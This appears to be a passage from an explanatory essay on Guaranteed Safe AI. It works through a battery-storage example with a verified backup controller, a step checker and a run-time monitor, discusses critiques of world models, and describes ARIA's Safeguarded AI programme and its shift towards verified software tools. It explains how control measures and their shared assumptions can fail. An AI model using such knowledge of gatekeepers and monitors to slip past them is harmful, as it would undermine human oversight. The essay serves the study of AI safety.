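Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be sound without being precise. For example, it may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Such a model also doesn't need complete starting data. To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing possible behaviours and requiring a proof that covers all of them.

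This answers Dickson's point about precision, but the 280 MW bound shows why it may not be enough. One commenter on Ammann's response asks how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another considers it laughable to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible.

In the battery case, an engineer can get a better bound by changing the town instead of the model. Suppose the utility installs equipment that caps the car chargers at 20 MW in total. If other demand stays below 90 MW, total demand is then at most 110 MW at any electricity price. If demand exceeds 100 MW for no more than two hours a day, the battery needs at most $10 \times 2 = 20$ MWh to cover the excess, ignoring losses. The AI system can trade with the other 40 MWh.

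A backup controller can protect this reserve. The black-box simplex design that Ammann describes relies on a simple backup, much as Asadi and Sharma's predictive controller does. Its checker only has to confirm that the backup could still keep the system safe after the next step or two. The backup discharges the battery whenever demand would overload the line. Before the daily peak, the checker accepts a five-minute command only if the line stays within its limit and at least 20 MWh remain afterwards. Discharging at 30 MW for five minutes uses 2.5 MWh, so the checker rejects that command when the battery holds less than 22.5 MWh. Proofs over short periods, which Dickson treats as a weakness, are enough for these checks, but the backup controller needs a proof that covers the whole peak.

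Ammann also proposes a run-time monitor that compares observations with the world model and hands control to the backup when they disagree. The monitor would be useful even if the guarantee were real, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor can check its conditions while the system runs. In the battery case, it would measure the charging load, the line's temperature and total demand. The commenter who doubts the over-approximations calls monitoring an excellent idea, but says a real guarantee would make it pointless.

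The monitor has to detect a problem early enough. If the charger limit fails when the battery holds 20 MWh, demand can reach 125 MW. The backup can then supply the missing 25 MW for only 48 minutes, after which someone has to disconnect customers. The proofs for the main controller and the backup both rely on the charger limit, so one fault can invalidate both.

Ammann considers the approach suitable for areas with solid scientific knowledge and no dominant chaotic dynamics, including electrical grids and supply chains. She considers it less suitable where safety depends on individual people whose actions do not average out, and does not recommend it for making chatbots safe. For the battery, this means the line and the storage are good candidates for proof, while demand needs physical limits or a statistical contract.

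Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not follow as directly as they suggest, because the system only has to predict what happens along the path it has chosen, and can correct mistakes as it goes, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that no human can audit.

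They have a stronger reply to the general complaint that models can be wrong. Any method for making AI systems safe relies on beliefs about the world, and writing those beliefs down as a formal model at least lets others check them. In the battery case, a reviewer who knows about power lines could notice that the model is missing a wire from the weather, whereas nobody could find that omission by reading the weights of a neural network.

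### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. ARIA also supported the work of Capucci and Myers and of Boyd and colleagues. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, sets out its plans as of May 2026.

ARIA's programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could operate in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI systems should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Because AI progressed faster than expected, ARIA has since cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand and put the £18 million set aside for training models towards software tools for modelling and proof. It also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become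 less likely, and now aims to make society more resilient instead.

The programme still depends on models that fit together, but differential equations, Markov processes, electronic circuits and hybrid automata each have their own modelling language. ARIA is betting that category theory, the branch of mathematics that Capucci and Myers use, can provide a common foundation for combining them. Ammann compares this ambition to the relational model of 1970, on which the database language SQL is based. The planned language should also be able to express comparisons with what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing, which a rule against price manipulation would need.

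The tools are designed for many AI agents working in parallel, and a small trusted program checks their proofs. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to make a decisive difference to the modelling before superintelligence. ARIA's plan relies on AI for both proofs and modelling, with people reviewing the models and specifications. Ammann cites as evidence of progress an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a task estimated at 2 to 17 weeks of human work. Software written to match an existing program is easier to check than a model of a town, because its output can be compared with the original program's.

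The first applications are in cybersecurity. An earlier US programme, HACMS, showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. Such proofs took too much work to scale to large systems, but ARIA expects AI to change this. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

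Cybersecurity avoids much of the difficulty with world models because a program's code is itself a formal object. The model can be nearly identical to what runs on the machine, apart from hardware faults and the behaviour of users. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can produce large proofs from many components, but it would provide little evidence about whether anyone can find all the couplings in a town. Ammann lists energy dispatch among the possible later applications and describes systems with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, as in the battery case. A real battery system of this kind would test both the proofs and the world model.
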